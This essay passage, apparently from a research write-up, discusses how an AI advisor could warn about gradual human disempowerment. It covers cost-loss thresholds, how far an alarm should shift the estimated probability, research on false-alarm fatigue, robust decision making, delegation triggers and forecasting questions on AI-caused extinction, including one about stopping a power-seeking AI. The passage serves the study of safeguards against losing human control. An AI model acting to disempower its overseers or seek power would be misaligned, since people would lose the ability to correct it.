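So even a 10 percent chance of missing the deadline is a strong reason to act early. The table also overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes the advisor will know the answer after a year. In the earlier example, it took almost nine years of monthly data to show a decline of half a point a year. If the advisor would learn almost nothing from another year of data, it has little reason to wait until it is much more than 2 percent sure.

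### How much an alarm tells the advisor

Suppose an advisor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people are losing control of a given institution. It has a set of indicators that raises an alarm in 70 percent of cases where the loss is real and 20 percent of cases where it isn't. Out of 1,000 such institutions, the indicators would raise 70 correct alarms among the 100 where people are losing control and 180 false ones among the other 900. So 70 of the 250 alarms would be correct, and an alarm raises the probability of a real loss from 10 percent to 28 percent.

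A 28 percent chance of a real loss is well above a bar of 2 percent, but so was the advisor's starting estimate of 10 percent. Even when the panel stays quiet, the chance is 4 percent (30 of 750 cases), which is still above the bar. The panel can therefore change a decision only if the precaution's bar lies between 4 and 28 percent.

For example, suppose the loss is 50 and each of these precautions would avert it. Regular drills that cost 0.5 are worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 1 percent, which it is with or without an alarm. A reserve team that costs 6 has a bar of 12 percent, so it's worthwhile only after an alarm. A halt to all new delegation that costs 20 has a bar of 40 percent, so it isn't justified even after an alarm. The advisor should therefore report the probability along with the alarm, since each precaution has a different bar.

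The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. The alarm would raise an estimate of 1 percent to only 3 percent, and an estimate of 30 percent to 60. So Davidson and Kulveit could disagree about what to do even if they agreed completely about the panel. A second alarm from an independent panel of the same quality would raise the 28 percent to 58, but the increase would be much smaller if both panels were responding to the same recession.

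### Do false alarms wear people out?

People may stop listening to an advisor whose warnings are usually wrong, and a low bar could then do more harm than good. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that people comply more often with a forecaster who sets a higher bar. In one of their cases, *C*/*L* is 1 percent and people are mildly intolerant of false alarms. Raising the bar from 1 percent to 30 percent then increases the share of people who comply from about 40 percent to 79 percent. If forecasts of every probability are equally common, this cuts the expected cost roughly in half.

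Raising the warning threshold helps much less when the event is rare and people respond only to near-certain warnings. It then saves under 5 percent, because forecasters are hardly ever that sure. Disempowerment could well be like this, since an advisor may never be 60 percent sure before the point of no return. Roulston and Smith also chose their link between threshold and compliance for illustration, and they say researchers know little about the real one.

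In experiments, false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings, though not by much. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), people in Britain decided over ten simulated seasons how much to pay for protection from extreme weather. One group's forecasts were designed so that over half the warnings would be false, compared with 28 percent for a control group. The first group paid less after a warning, but the stated probability of extreme weather affected payments much more than the history of false alarms. People who had experienced missed alarms paid more, whether or not they got a warning.

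Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants got advice on when to salt icy roads. They followed it less often when 68 percent of the recommendations were false alarms (38 of 56) than when 64 percent were (29 of 45). The effect was moderate, but the two false alarm rates were also close.

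Studies of real hazards disagree. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false alarm rate for tornadoes didn't predict whether residents in the southeastern United States took protective action. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 people in the Kyushu region of Japan. Those who believed that more of the warnings were false were less likely to evacuate, but their beliefs were not significantly related to the actual rate. An advisor's reputation for false alarms could therefore differ from its actual record.

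Explaining the warning seems to help. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), false alarms generally don't reduce people's response as long as they understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), however, reports that warnings have become less effective over time for hazards with a high share of false alarms, though it too recommends transparency.

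This evidence may not apply to slow losses. People find out within hours whether a tornado came, but a warning about 2050 may go decades without being proved right or wrong. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet discusses a related problem with unlikely dangers. If someone correctly warns of a 10 percent risk, nothing will happen nine times out of ten, but careless alarmists can use the same reasoning to excuse any number of failed warnings. The blogger proposes scoring each person's whole record. For an advisor on disempowerment, most of that record would have to be claims that people can check within a few years.

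Human experts may also require too much certainty before they warn. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hold back warnings about unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. They were most reluctant when they would be warning alone or when the risk was speculative. An AI advisor could pick up the same reluctance if it learned when to warn from experts' published warnings, even with no reputation to protect.

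### Warning without a forecast

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, which an advisor may not have under deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) summarises an alternative developed at RAND called Robust Decision Making. Analysts test a proposed plan in computer models under a great many assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, then change the plan or add signposts to it. A signpost is an observable sign that one of the plan's assumptions is failing, and people decide in advance how they will respond to it.

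In an early application, Lempert and a colleague compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they ran both policies through 1,611 combinations of them, all of which reproduced the history from 1950 to 2000. Projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten, so the model was useless as a forecast. But the tax alone did better only if new technology spread easily and climate change did little damage, so a government could choose between the policies by judging how likely those conditions were. Later studies were much larger. One on water supply, described in Lempert (2016), tested plans against 24,000 possible futures.

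An advisor could give a similar warning about disempowerment. Suppose an office hands its benefit claims to an AI system but keeps 50 people who can still do the work. Running the office without AI takes 1,000 people. Everyone who knows the work can train two others a year, so the number of trained people triples each year and grows 27-fold in three years, which would turn 50 people into 1,350. If the government had three years' notice to take the work back, it would need to start with at least 38 trained people, because 38 × 27 is 1,026 and 37 × 27 is only 999. The signpost is the size of the reserve, and the response is to hire when it approaches 38.

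The advisor can give this warning without predicting whether the government will ever need to take the work back. It must predict how fast people learn, but the office can check that by training a few people. A plan for a whole country would rest on many more predictions, including some about how companies and rival states would behave, which are harder to check.

A serious objection is that almost any policy fails in some model, so an advisor that runs 24,000 futures and warns about every failure will warn about almost every policy. It could ignore failures that every available plan shares, since those don't help anyone choose. For the rest, it could use the cost-loss rule. If doubling the reserve costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50, doubling is worthwhile when the conditions in which the smaller reserve fails are more than 2 percent likely, and someone has to judge only whether they are.

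An advisor can't make that judgment from the share of runs that fail. A plan might fail in 300 of 1,000 runs just because the analysts included a lot of pessimistic assumptions. In the carbon study, analysts could discard combinations that contradicted fifty years of history. There is no such history of societies that have handed most of their decisions to AI, so an advisor would have much less reason to discard a wild model. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios for AI policy instead of preparing for the few most likely ones. That guards against relying on a single forecast, but even thousands of runs would miss any cause of disempowerment that nobody put into the model.

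### Trigger levels and cumulative reviews

When an indicator reaches a warning level, people may find reasons to carry on. They can make this harder by agreeing on the indicator, the level and the response before anyone knows whose project the response would stop. Writing the level down also protects against a shifting baseline.

Suppose supervisors normally catch 90 percent of planted errors. The agency tests them with 50 planted errors every quarter and has agreed to pause new delegation if they catch fewer than 40. If their skill hasn't changed, bad luck will cause a pause after about 1 percent of tests, or in about 4 percent of years. If they have slipped to 80 percent, a single test has a 42 percent chance of causing a pause, and a year of four tests has an 88 percent chance. Anyone can check afterwards whether supervisors caught fewer than 40 and whether the agency paused as it had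 promised.

It's harder to say where the level should be. Moon and Boudreaux recommend different minimum levels of human participation in different domains, depending on what legitimacy and reversibility require. The cost-loss rule also supports varying the level, since an irreversible loss justifies an earlier trigger. Without past cases, though, any level is partly a guess. A trigger also misses whatever the indicator doesn't cover. For example, supervisors could catch every planted error in an agency even though no minister can change its aims any more.

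Reviews of the cumulative effect of many delegations would cover the steps that look harmless one at a time, but they need to be frequent enough. In the earlier example, each delegation made 1 percent of the remaining reversible decisions irreversible, and the legislature's lower limit was 80 percent still reversible. If reviewers check after every 20 delegations, they find 82 percent still reversible at the first review and 67 percent at the second, well past the limit. If they check after every five, they discover that the limit has been passed when 78 percent are still reversible.

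Reviews should also come after a set number of delegations instead of on fixed dates. At ten delegations a year, a yearly review works tolerably well and would find the breach at 74 percent. At forty a year, the first review comes at 67 percent. Reviewers have to compare each result with the original state, and they need records from all agencies. They would still miss work that moved to AI through a software update nobody recorded. If they only added up the separate effects of each change, they could also miss changes that do more damage in combination, as Hungary's election rules did.

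### Questions that would change the forecast

An advisor must also choose what to watch. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding near-term questions whose answers would most change a long-run estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, named events that would change it, and estimated the new probability if one of those events happened. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute estimating each question, which helped the team choose a shorter list for more careful forecasts. Eleven experts also rated some of the shortlisted questions.

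The score for a question is the share of a person's uncertainty about the long-run outcome that they expect the answer to remove. Suppose you put the long-run risk at 10 percent and think a certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, your estimate rises to 30 percent, and if it doesn't, your estimate falls to 5 percent. If uncertainty is measured in bits, as empowerment is, you would expect the answer to remove about 14 percent of yours. A dramatic sign is a poor one to watch for if it will almost certainly never appear. For example, an event that would raise your estimate to 90 percent but has only a one in a thousand chance of happening would score about half a percent.

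McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with popular AI questions on Metaculus and a similar platform, Manifold. According to the superforecasters' ratings, the team's questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). The team's questions for 2050 to 2070 were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

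Among the 2030 questions, superforecasters and experts both ranked one about "administrative disempowerment" first. It asks whether AI systems will shut many people out of some part of ordinary life, for instance by keeping at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or freezing the assets of 1 percent of its population for more than a year. The superforecasters thought on average that this would make extinction about 13 times as likely, while the experts thought it would make it about twice as likely. One very high rating accounts for much of the question's success. The two groups disagreed widely about some of the others:

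| Question | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| AI developers have to stop a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| High investment in AI but poor signs on safety by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Most of these figures are low, so even a well-chosen question would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The groups were small and disagreed from the start, with the superforecasters putting the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent on average and the experts at about 17 percent. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that nobody knows how accurate such conditional forecasts are, and that participants often gave incoherent ones at first. The scores measure what people expect would change their minds, which may not be what predicts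 the outcome.

To apply this to gradual disempowerment, researchers would need to define the loss, then repeat the exercise with a different long-run question. The top 2030 question describes a visible shock, but people could lose most of their influence without AI freezing anyone's bank account. AI systems could make the exercise much less work by drafting and rating thousands of questions. But if the same model rated them all, questions about a sign it couldn't interpret would score badly every time.

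The method's most informative signs may also come too late. The experts expected questions for 2050 to 2070 to remove 5.9 percent of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.6 percent for the 2030 questions. An advisor could start by using answers to the less informative early questions to decide on small precautions such as drills. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the forecasters again once the 2030 answers are in, to see whether they change their estimates as much as they said they would.
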